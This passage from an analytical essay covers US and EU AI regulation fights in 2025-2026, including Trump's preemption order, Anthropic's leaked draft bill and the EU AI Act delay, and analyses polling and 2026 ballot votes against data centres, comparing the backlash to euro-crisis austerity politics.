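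Trump's executive order resembles the euro crisis more closely than any other step in this fight. In that crisis, lenders shielded policies from opposition by making them conditions of money that governments needed. The order needed no vote, so its opponents had no chance to defeat it in Congress. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union complained that Trump was doubling down on a policy that Congress had rejected "not once, but twice", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs executive order to combat state AI regulation*.

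But a president cannot repeal a state law, and California needs a broadband grant much less than Greece needed its next loan. New York's governor signed a safety law for frontier AI later the same month. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the group has contested every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since the order.

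### From a ban to a bargain

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its proposals in the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The administration again cited national competitiveness and the patchwork of state laws, and added a constitutional argument that states should not regulate AI development because it was "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications". States would keep their general laws on fraud and consumer protection, and their power to decide where data centres may go.

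The interstate argument has some merit. A company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rules for the whole country. But this is a case for federal regulation, and in the same document the White House advised Congress not to create any new body to regulate AI, leaving the job to existing agencies and the industry's own standards. If Congress had followed both recommendations, the states would have lost their power over frontier development without any new regulator taking it over.

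Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wanted a law "this year" and "as fast as we can", according to Fox News' *White House unveils its first federal AI framework*. But the framework's proposals did not bind Congress, which had no deadline like Merkel's.

In June two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a compromise on preemption. Their 269-page draft bill would regulate AI and override some state laws. The override would last three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), compared with the ten years the House had wanted in 2025. Obernolte had looked for a Democratic partner for months. Trahan saw rapid progress in AI as a reason to regulate it. She wrote that she joined because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to LawAI, a legal think tank.

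McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that by September members of Congress were more willing to regulate AI development, and they had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers. But they had not agreed on any, and Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

### Anthropic's leaked draft

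In June, Anthropic asked Congress not to override state laws unless it passed a federal law at least as strong as the company's own proposals, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Critics found the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July.

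*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under the draft, outside evaluators would check the most powerful models every 180 days, and a federal court in Washington could suspend a model for an initial 45 days. The Commerce Department would have to persuade the court that there was a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. No other agency could suspend a model. States could no longer make their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting or outside evaluation, but they would keep their laws on child safety and civil rights. These details come from Rijo and from *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

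The draft's "Findings" section, where American bills usually explain why a law is needed, was empty. After the leak, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, gave the reasons in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in full in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino argued that common federal standards made sense for disclosure and incident reporting, and that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any law that did not also limit regulation. He was judging which bill could pass, and did not argue that AI was unstoppable. He explained that the draft left out Amodei's ideas about pacing the frontier because they were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become law.

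That last omission matters more than the wording on states, because Anthropic was circulating a bill with no way to control the pace of AI after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly asked for one. But Amodei later said that he had not read the draft and that his staff had gone further than they were meant to, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). His essay on why AI cannot be stopped therefore does little to explain what the draft contains.

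Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill could forestall stronger regulation later. This worry about shielding is serious because Congress rarely returns to a subject soon after passing a major law on it. Mowshowitz objected that the government should be able to halt a dangerous model first and argue in court afterwards. Anthropic had shown the text to only a few congressional offices, so most opponents had no say while it was private. Within four days of the leak, however, the company promised to rewrite the part on state laws. Cimino said it would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model.

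By early December 2026 Congress had passed neither a general ban on state AI laws nor a federal standard to replace them. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will take control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive, but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

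### Europe delays its own law

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 and meant to apply most of it by August 2026. Dozens of large European companies asked for a two-year pause in July 2025, and a European Commission spokesman ruled one out. In September Mario Draghi, who wrote a report on Europe's weak competitiveness for the Commission after leaving the ECB, called for a pause in the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI. In November the Commission proposed delaying those rules until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. It argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and that simpler rules would help European businesses compete.

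The competitiveness argument resembles Blair's about globalisation, and it helped to soften a law that elected politicians had already passed. But the Commission needed the consent of the European Parliament and the national governments, so opponents could fight the delay in both. The high-risk rules also deal mainly with uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models had begun to apply in August 2025, so the proposal is weak evidence that Europe has given up on governing frontier AI.

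### Money and the claim of necessity

Companies spend heavily on politicians, which suggests that the inevitability claim has not taken AI out of politics. Leading the Future, the fund that Brockman supports, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's safety law and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. The companies also lobby against each other in the states. Anthropic supported the AI safety provisions of a Massachusetts bill and OpenAI objected to them, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

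A fund that threatens to pay for hostile advertisements gives a legislator a reason to drop a bill that might work, while someone who says that AI cannot be stopped tries to convince the legislator that the bill would achieve nothing. If money is the main influence, we would expect legislators to keep proposing strict bills, many of which would fail or emerge weaker. If the claim is the main influence, we would expect even legislators who neither want nor fear the industry's money to stop proposing strict bills.

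The states look more like the first case. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the toughest state bills failed, while more modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. In California, for example, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophe, and a year later he signed a milder law based mostly on disclosure. The industry had lobbied hard against the vetoed bill. Newsom said he vetoed it because it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security, which is an objection to the bill's design rather than a claim of inevitability.

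Money's influence also has limits, as Microsoft and Meta discovered in July 2025. It can overlap with the influence of inevitability claims, because a company can pay lobbyists and researchers to spread the belief that regulation is futile. Outsiders would then find it very hard to tell whether the money or the belief had persuaded a legislator.

The claim is more likely to have narrowed debate about pausing AI than debate about other AI policies. Legislators have written many bills on testing, disclosure and licensing, but far fewer on halting the development of stronger models, although well-known scientists have asked for a halt since 2023. Blumenthal's remark suggests one reason. Legislators may also have thought a pause too costly, or concluded that it would fail without China, and they could hold either view without believing that AI is inevitable. Debate about a pause continues, however.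 Senator Bernie Sanders called in December 2025 for a halt to building new data centres, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have since begun to discuss limits on the pace of development.

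## Public opposition to AI, its causes and its outlets in party politics

*Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that seven in ten Americans told Gallup in May 2026 that they opposed the construction of an AI data centre in their area, 48% of them strongly opposed among all respondents. The New Republic noted that opposition to nuclear power plants never rose above 63% in one of Gallup's long-running surveys. We can't infer the cause of the opposition to data centres from its size. Critics of austerity might expect such a reaction from people who keep hearing that nobody can stop AI, but a voter can object to a data centre because of the noise or the power bill without ever having heard of Altman or Amodei.

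### Data centres and the technology inside them

More Americans dislike data centres than dislike AI. In a September 2026 poll by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, 58% viewed data centres unfavourably and 51% viewed AI unfavourably, while 55% used AI at least once a week (Boudreau, *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, 2026). When the project asked again on 1–5 October, opinion of AI had improved to 46% favourable and 45% unfavourable (Navigator Research, *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling*, 2026).

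People are more pessimistic when asked where AI is heading. In August the Pew Research Center reported that 52% of Americans were "more concerned than excited" about the increased use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. An Economist/YouGov poll that spring found that over 70% thought AI was advancing too quickly, including 68% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here*, which reported that poll, also cited a more positive international finding from Stanford that the share of people who expected AI to do more good than harm rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025 across the countries surveyed.

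The hostility to data centres is recent. In September 2025 the news outlet Heatmap found that Americans who supported a local data centre outnumbered opponents by two points. By February 2026 opponents led by 24 points, according to a *New York Times* column by David Wallace-Wells quoted in New Savanna's *The populist backlash against A.I. is accelerating* (2026). In Navigator's polls, opposition to a local data centre rose from 32% in December 2025 to 58% in September 2026. The pollsters worded their questions differently, so the trend within each series is more reliable than comparisons between them.

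### Votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, the day of the midterm elections, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost every vote except one in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three quarters of 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing before large industrial projects.

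Alex Lundry, who ran an online tracker of the votes, used a wider definition and counted 47 measures, of which the industry lost 46. In Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, the average vote for restrictions depends on what the measure asked:

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote to restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory question on whether to allow data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Decision on a particular project | 6 | 79% |
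| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Temporary halt | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Rules of procedure that do not mention data centres | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, set financial conditions for large data centres and passed with 87%.

These are landslides, but only about 260,000 people voted in them, and towns where nobody objected had no reason to hold a vote. Some of the votes took place because local opponents had collected signatures, as in Wilmington, Ohio. The council there had rezoned about 546 acres of farmland for data centres, and about 80% of voters overturned the decision even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed in the summer.

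Voters also removed officials. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that voters in Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, recalled the mayor and two commissioners who had backed it. Festus, Missouri, had voted out local officials over a data centre earlier in the year. In June, J. Stuart Adams, the long-serving president of Utah's state senate, lost a Republican primary after local people objected to a 40,000-acre complex. Adams's defeat is particularly good evidence because the voters were Republicans choosing between Republicans, so national anger at Trump can't explain it.

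A few opponents have turned to violence. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco, and someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre.

### What "AI populism" means

In *AI populism's warning shots*, published on jasmi.news in April 2026, the writer Jasmine Sun defined AI populism as a worldview that treats AI as "an elite political project to be resisted" as well as a technology. People who hold it think that out-of-touch billionaires are forcing AI on an unwilling public to lay off workers and watch everyone else. They don't much care whether a chatbot is useful to them.

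This fits the usual definition of populism. It also includes the complaint about lost choice, since it describes the public as "unwilling". But Precariat Musings' *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash*, which quotes Sun's definition at length, questions whether most people are forming a new worldview around AI. On that view, they already resented elites, and AI is the latest thing elites have done.

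Much of the opposition is not populist by either account. A farmer who votes against a data centre because it would drain the local well may think its owners are honest. The members of the coalition have little in common except their opposition to AI. Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing an interview with Sun, lists them as unions worried about jobs, social conservatives alarmed by AI companions, environmentalists, and defenders of states' rights.

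### Five explanations and what each predicts

If claims of inevitability cause the opposition, it should look different from opposition to high bills or lost jobs. The main candidates would produce these patterns:

| Explanation | Who should object most | Where | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power bills and local nuisance | People on low incomes and neighbours of planned sites | Areas with many new data centres | As bills rise or a developer announces a project |
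| Fear for jobs | Office workers and young people looking for a first job | Cities with a lot of office work | After layoffs, or forecasts of them |
| Distrust of rich owners | People who distrust big business, in both parties | Anywhere, but especially where companies get tax breaks | As the owners become more prominent in politics |
| Harms and incidents | Parents and people worried about security | Wherever the news reaches | Soon after an incident |
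| Being told there is no choice | People who have heard the claim and resent it | Places where officials decided without asking | When leaders make the claim or dismiss objections |

The explanations overlap, because someone can resent a billionaire precisely for raising the power bill. Still, the polls favour some of them over others.

### Bills and the neighbourhood

The most common complaint about data centres is the cost of electricity. In Navigator's September poll, 44% chose energy use and higher utility bills as a main concern and 38% chose water. In a TrueDot survey on 29 October, higher electricity bills came first at 23%, ahead of harm from AI at 15%. A University of Houston poll found that 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data centre to raise their bill.

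The geography of opposition supports the same conclusion. Navigator found AI least popular in the Midwest and the South, where companies are building most of the data centres, and less popular in the countryside than in cities. When Stockton University asked New Jersey voters about data centres in the country as a whole, they split 40% to 40%, but 52% opposed them in their own state and 65% opposed one in their own town. People who mainly feared the technology would have little reason to care how close the data centre was.

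People who identify with Trump's MAGA movement draw the same distinction. In a CNBC poll that October, nearly 55% of them wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27% wanted a pause. But 29% would support a data centre within ten miles of home, and 40% would oppose it (Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026)).

Local concerns explain only part of the opposition, because most people who think new data centres are bad for the country do not live near a planned site. In a YouGov poll of 28–31 August, 51% said new data centres were bad for the country and only 20% said they were good (*Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community*, 2026). In Navigator's series, the share who thought they were bad for the country rose from 18% to 41% in nine months.

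The differences between parties are also too large to be explained by electricity bills alone, since Republicans pay them too. In the CBS exit poll of November 2026, 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community. Some of the gap probably reflects concern about the environment, which has grown mostly among Democrats. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact in September, up from 41% a year earlier. Partisanship may also explain some of the gap, since Trump has promoted the industry. *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) reports that attitudes had grown more hostile and more polarised by July.

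Voters may also be wrong about why their energy bills went up. The war with Iran raised energy prices in 2026, and The New Republic suggests that people in Republican states are more willing to blame data centres than the president. Their anger would still be real, but lower energy prices might then calm it without any change in AI policy.

### Jobs, owners and accidents

Fear of job losses explains public opinion of AI better than it explains the votes on data centres. Pew found that 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, mainly because they expected it to take jobs. Executives have given them reason to expect this. Amodei said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, though he later said he had overstated the damage.

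Gultasli, in *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*, interviewed a political scientist who thinks this could broaden populism, because AI threatens skilled workers, whereas earlier machines mostly replaced manual ones. But the people most opposed to local data centres in Navigator's poll were older, poorer or from the Midwest. A retired couple in rural Ohio has less to fear from the automation of legal work than a graduate in Boston does, though the graduate may be just as angry and have had no data centre to vote against.

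A University of Southern California survey found that distrust of the owners crosses party lines (Millman, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*). Candidates often campaigned on it too. Paige Cognetti, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, recalled the companies that had once "taken what they wanted and left us with their mess to clean up" (Garekar, 2026, *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states*). In Texas, an organiser said that rural people saw the same politicians closing schools for lack of money and giving billions to data centres (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). The state's tax break for data centres costs close to $3.3 billion, by one estimate.

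This campaign material is populist in the ordinary sense and would work equally well against a mining company. Campaigners choose messages they expect to succeed, so it is fair evidence of what voters already felt. It doesn't show how much of that feeling was resentment of the rich and how much was worry about money, because a tax break for a billionaire's company can provoke both.

Harms and incidents seem to contribute less to public opposition than one might expect, given that the companies disclosed a series of accidents with their own models during the year. Net opinion of AI recovered by ten points between Navigator's September and October polls, whereas it should have worsened steadily if incidents were the main cause. A month is a short time, and the companies disclosed more incidents after the second poll. But a large majority still opposed local data centres in the November exit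 polls, so that opposition evidently does not depend on a month of bad news about AI.

### Being told there is no choice

Some people object to the claim itself. In 2025 the AI Now Institute called for a fight against the industry's vision and warned that accepting it as "inevitable" would deprive much of the public of a say. Wallace-Wells wrote that if the future lies with AI, "as we are so often told", many people are unsettled and some are outraged that so few control it. In May 2026 graduating students in Florida booed a property executive for calling AI the next Industrial Revolution. They may have been objecting to the suggestion that they had no say in the matter, or they may have been worried about finding work.

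There is better evidence that people resent local officials who decide without them. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, more than the 23% who named the data centres themselves. In Navigator's September poll, about a quarter of respondents worried that officials were approving data centres with too much secrecy and too little say for residents, though many more worried about bills and water.

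A council that signs a secret agreement with a developer is more like a euro-area government that accepts loan conditions before an election than like an executive who says AI cannot be stopped. The council and the government have made decisions that voters may find hard to reverse, while the executive is only making a forecast. A voter could be furious with the council without having an opinion on whether AI can be stopped.

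The ballot results provide a modest test of whether people wanted a say for its own sake. If they did, measures giving residents more control over development in general should have been popular, but these were the least popular of all. Grove City, Ohio, passed a requirement for public votes on big developments with only 55%, while bans on data centres elsewhere won more than 70%. This may be partly because rules about procedure are dull and zoning also restricts what people can do with their own land. But the pattern suggests that most voters cared more about stopping data centres than about who had the power to stop them, much as Spaniards in the survey experiment cared more about austerity than about who had imposed it.

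The timing also does not fit well with the idea that claims of inevitability caused the opposition. Executives and senators were already calling AI unstoppable in 2023, but opposition to data centres took off only around the end of 2025, as construction spread. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that Black environmental organisers had been fighting such projects for years over pollution and utility costs, objections that did not depend on Amodei's essay.

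None of these polls isolates the effect of believing that AI is unavoidable. To do so, a survey would have to ask whether governments could slow AI if they wanted to, then compare people who gave different answers but had similar jobs, bills and politics. It could also ask how angry they were, whether they had given up, and whether they wanted regulation, since believing that AI is certain to arrive might lead to any of these responses. An experiment that varied only whether people were told AI is unavoidable would be better still.

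The claim that AI cannot be stopped has become common enough that even someone involved in the polling has made it. Michael Greenstone, who directs the institute that worked with AP-NORC on the September survey, doubted that anyone would be "putting the milk back in the bottle". The published results don't show whether respondents agreed with him.

The research on acceptance and resistance suggests why opponents might concentrate on data centres even if they dislike AI more generally. In the speed-limit experiment, people resisted a restriction that was likely but still undecided, and came to terms with one that was certain. A data centre waiting for planning permission is likely but undecided, while progress in AI may feel certain to someone with no influence over OpenAI. The New Republic similarly argues that most Americans can do little about the models or the investors but can do something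 about a building. If this is right, the inevitability claim may have directed anger towards data centres more than it caused the anger. Nobody has tested that, and the simpler explanation is that people vote against data centres because they don't want to live near them.

### What the sceptics expected

Two commentators warned early that the political importance of public opposition to AI was easy to exaggerate. Eric Levitz, in Vox's *The political backlash to AI is overstated* (2025), responded to Democrats who wanted their party to become loudly anti-AI. He objected that people can dislike something without voting on it, and that AI ranked low among their concerns. Yglesias argued in *I’m not convinced the “A.I. backlash” is real* (February 2026) that opponents of data centres were worried about local effects, not AI.

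Levitz was largely right about the ranking. Only 16% of Americans named AI as a priority for the president and Congress in September 2026, compared with 60% who named inflation, though the figure for AI was up from 7% the previous December. Estimates of how much AI mattered to voters in November varied with the wording of the question. In the NBC exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but about 90% said the same of corruption and the cost of living, and more than 70% said it of the Iran war and immigration enforcement. In an AP survey, about a quarter of voters called AI data centres "crucial". When TrueDot asked voters for the single most important issue, 3% chose AI data centres, which ranked 14th out of 15.

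TrueDot also tested the effect of question wording. It asked a random half of its 1,952 registered voters how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% said data centres had influenced their vote. People tend to give some importance to whatever an interviewer mentions, so the 56% in the NBC poll is probably too high. OpenAI paid for the survey, which is a reason for caution about the low ranking, but its interest can't easily explain the 24-point gap between two random halves of the same sample.

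The election results are harder to interpret. Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio by about five points after calling the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) also reports that remark. For the first time since 1996, Democrats took control of the Georgia commission that regulates electricity prices.

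Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) and the campaign group Climate Power both conclude that opposition to data centres helped Democrats. Climate Power had commissioned an exit poll in which battleground voters preferred Democrats on AI data centres by 21 points (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026)). But voters can prefer a party on an issue without changing their vote over it. Democrats also did well nationally that night, as the party out of power usually does in a midterm, and would have won some of these races anyway.

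CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most people who opposed data centres voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed them but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, so for these voters, at least, the issue did not outweigh party loyalty. Tom Tiffany, the Republican candidate for governor of Wisconsin, ran advertisements attacking his Democratic opponent for suggesting that the state could become an AI data hub "for the entire globe". He still lost (CBS News, *Democrat David Crowley wins Wisconsin governor's race, defeating Trump ally Tom Tiffany*, 2026), in a year that favoured Democrats.

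Yglesias was right about most of what drove the local votes, though the rise in the share of people who think data centres are bad for the whole country is some evidence against his view. Both sceptics also underestimated how much politicians would react. An issue that decides few votes can still frighten a candidate in a close race. After the previous year's elections, Fortune (2025) had already reported that some observers expected data centres to become a populist wedge issue.

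### Opponents in both parties

Among Democrats, the strongest opposition comes from the left. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want a national halt to data-centre construction, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed taxing AI companies directly, according to the Financial Times' *The coming rise of anti-AI populism*. Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told the newspaper that the places most exposed to AI's benefits and harms tend to vote Democratic. He thinks the party has more to gain from opposing AI than the Republicans do, but could split between populists and those who want to share in the benefits.

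Democratic governors have mostly moved towards the opponents. Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania boasted in 2025 of a $20 billion Amazon investment in AI infrastructure. In 2026, facing a Republican who campaigned on halting data centres, he denounced "predatory developers" and signed an order that gave local governments more say. In New York, Kathy Hochul announced the first statewide moratorium.

The Republicans are more obviously divided, because their president is the industry's main political ally. Senator Josh Hawley urged his colleagues in April 2026 to refuse money from pro-AI groups and warned of a "political cost". Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, fought the proposed ban on state AI laws and signed the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Both men object to powerful technology companies, and Bannon also objects to the technology those companies hope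 to build. Tiffany objected in Wisconsin to where the data centres would go, a much easier position for a Trump ally to hold.

Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, changed course on 21 September and told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres. Six weeks later he lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had blamed him for the speed of the construction. She might have won for other reasons, but his order had made it harder for him to argue that the boom was unstoppable.

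Europe's populists don't have an equally clear position. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) argues that AI companies and populist politicians are converging because both dislike the institutions that restrain them. If so, the parties that gained from the euro crisis would be allies of the AI industry rather than outlets for anger at it. A party that resents Brussels does have a motive to attack the EU's AI Act, but the argument is based on shared interests, not on a survey of what the parties propose.

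Italy shows that a populist in office can favour regulating AI, though one country is too little to generalise from. In September 2025 its parliament passed a national AI law under Giorgia Meloni, whose party many scholars class as radical-right populist. The law requires parental consent before children under 14 can use AI and makes harmful deepfakes a crime.

### Whether the main parties are absorbing the opposition

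In the survey experiments on austerity, voters left the main parties when both proposed cuts and had less reason to leave when one refused. Some of the same conditions existed in American politics in 2025. Shapiro, a Democrat, and Abbott, a Republican, were both courting data centres, and residents who didn't want a data centre had few prominent allies.

That agreement broke down within about a year. The Democratic candidates in Texas, Ohio and Georgia ran against the data centres, as did the Republicans in Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. Angry voters in these states could support a main-party candidate who shared their complaint, which Greek and Spanish voters could seldom do in 2011. The industry had also spent heavily on the election through its political funds, with little success. The existing parties are absorbing much of the opposition to data centres, and are doing so faster than Europe's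 parties responded to anger over austerity.

The comparison is imperfect because the American electoral system makes it very hard for a new party to win elections. Voters who in Spain would found a party like Podemos instead take over a party primary in Utah or recall a mayor in Ohio. The lack of a new anti-AI party is therefore weak evidence that voters are content with the existing parties. In a September Navigator poll, many respondents trusted neither party to handle AI and data centres, and in October the Democrats had only a small advantage on AI.

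The parties have also taken up opposition to data centres more fully than unease about the technology itself. Over 70% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, but few legislators have proposed halting the development of stronger models. If the euro finding carries over, voters are more likely to defect over the technology than over data centres, because the parties offer them less choice on it. There is little sign of this so far, probably because most people who think AI is moving too fast care more about the price of groceries. A sharp rise in unemployment among office workers could quickly change their priorities.

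Much also depends on what the winners do in office. Hinojosa has promised a moratorium until Texas passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights, and the legislative session that could pass them ends in mid-2027. Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of the country's planned capacity, so the new governors could slow the industry considerably. They will also face pressure from builders, utilities and towns that want the tax revenue.

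CBPP, a budget think tank, found that at least 25 states considered bills to cut tax subsidies for data centres in 2026, but only eight passed one and only Maine repealed all the subsidies. Ireland's Labour Party lost two thirds of its vote after promising an alternative to the European Central Bank's approach and then carrying out the loan programme. A governor who campaigned against data centres and then approved them would give voters much the same reason to vote for someone else.
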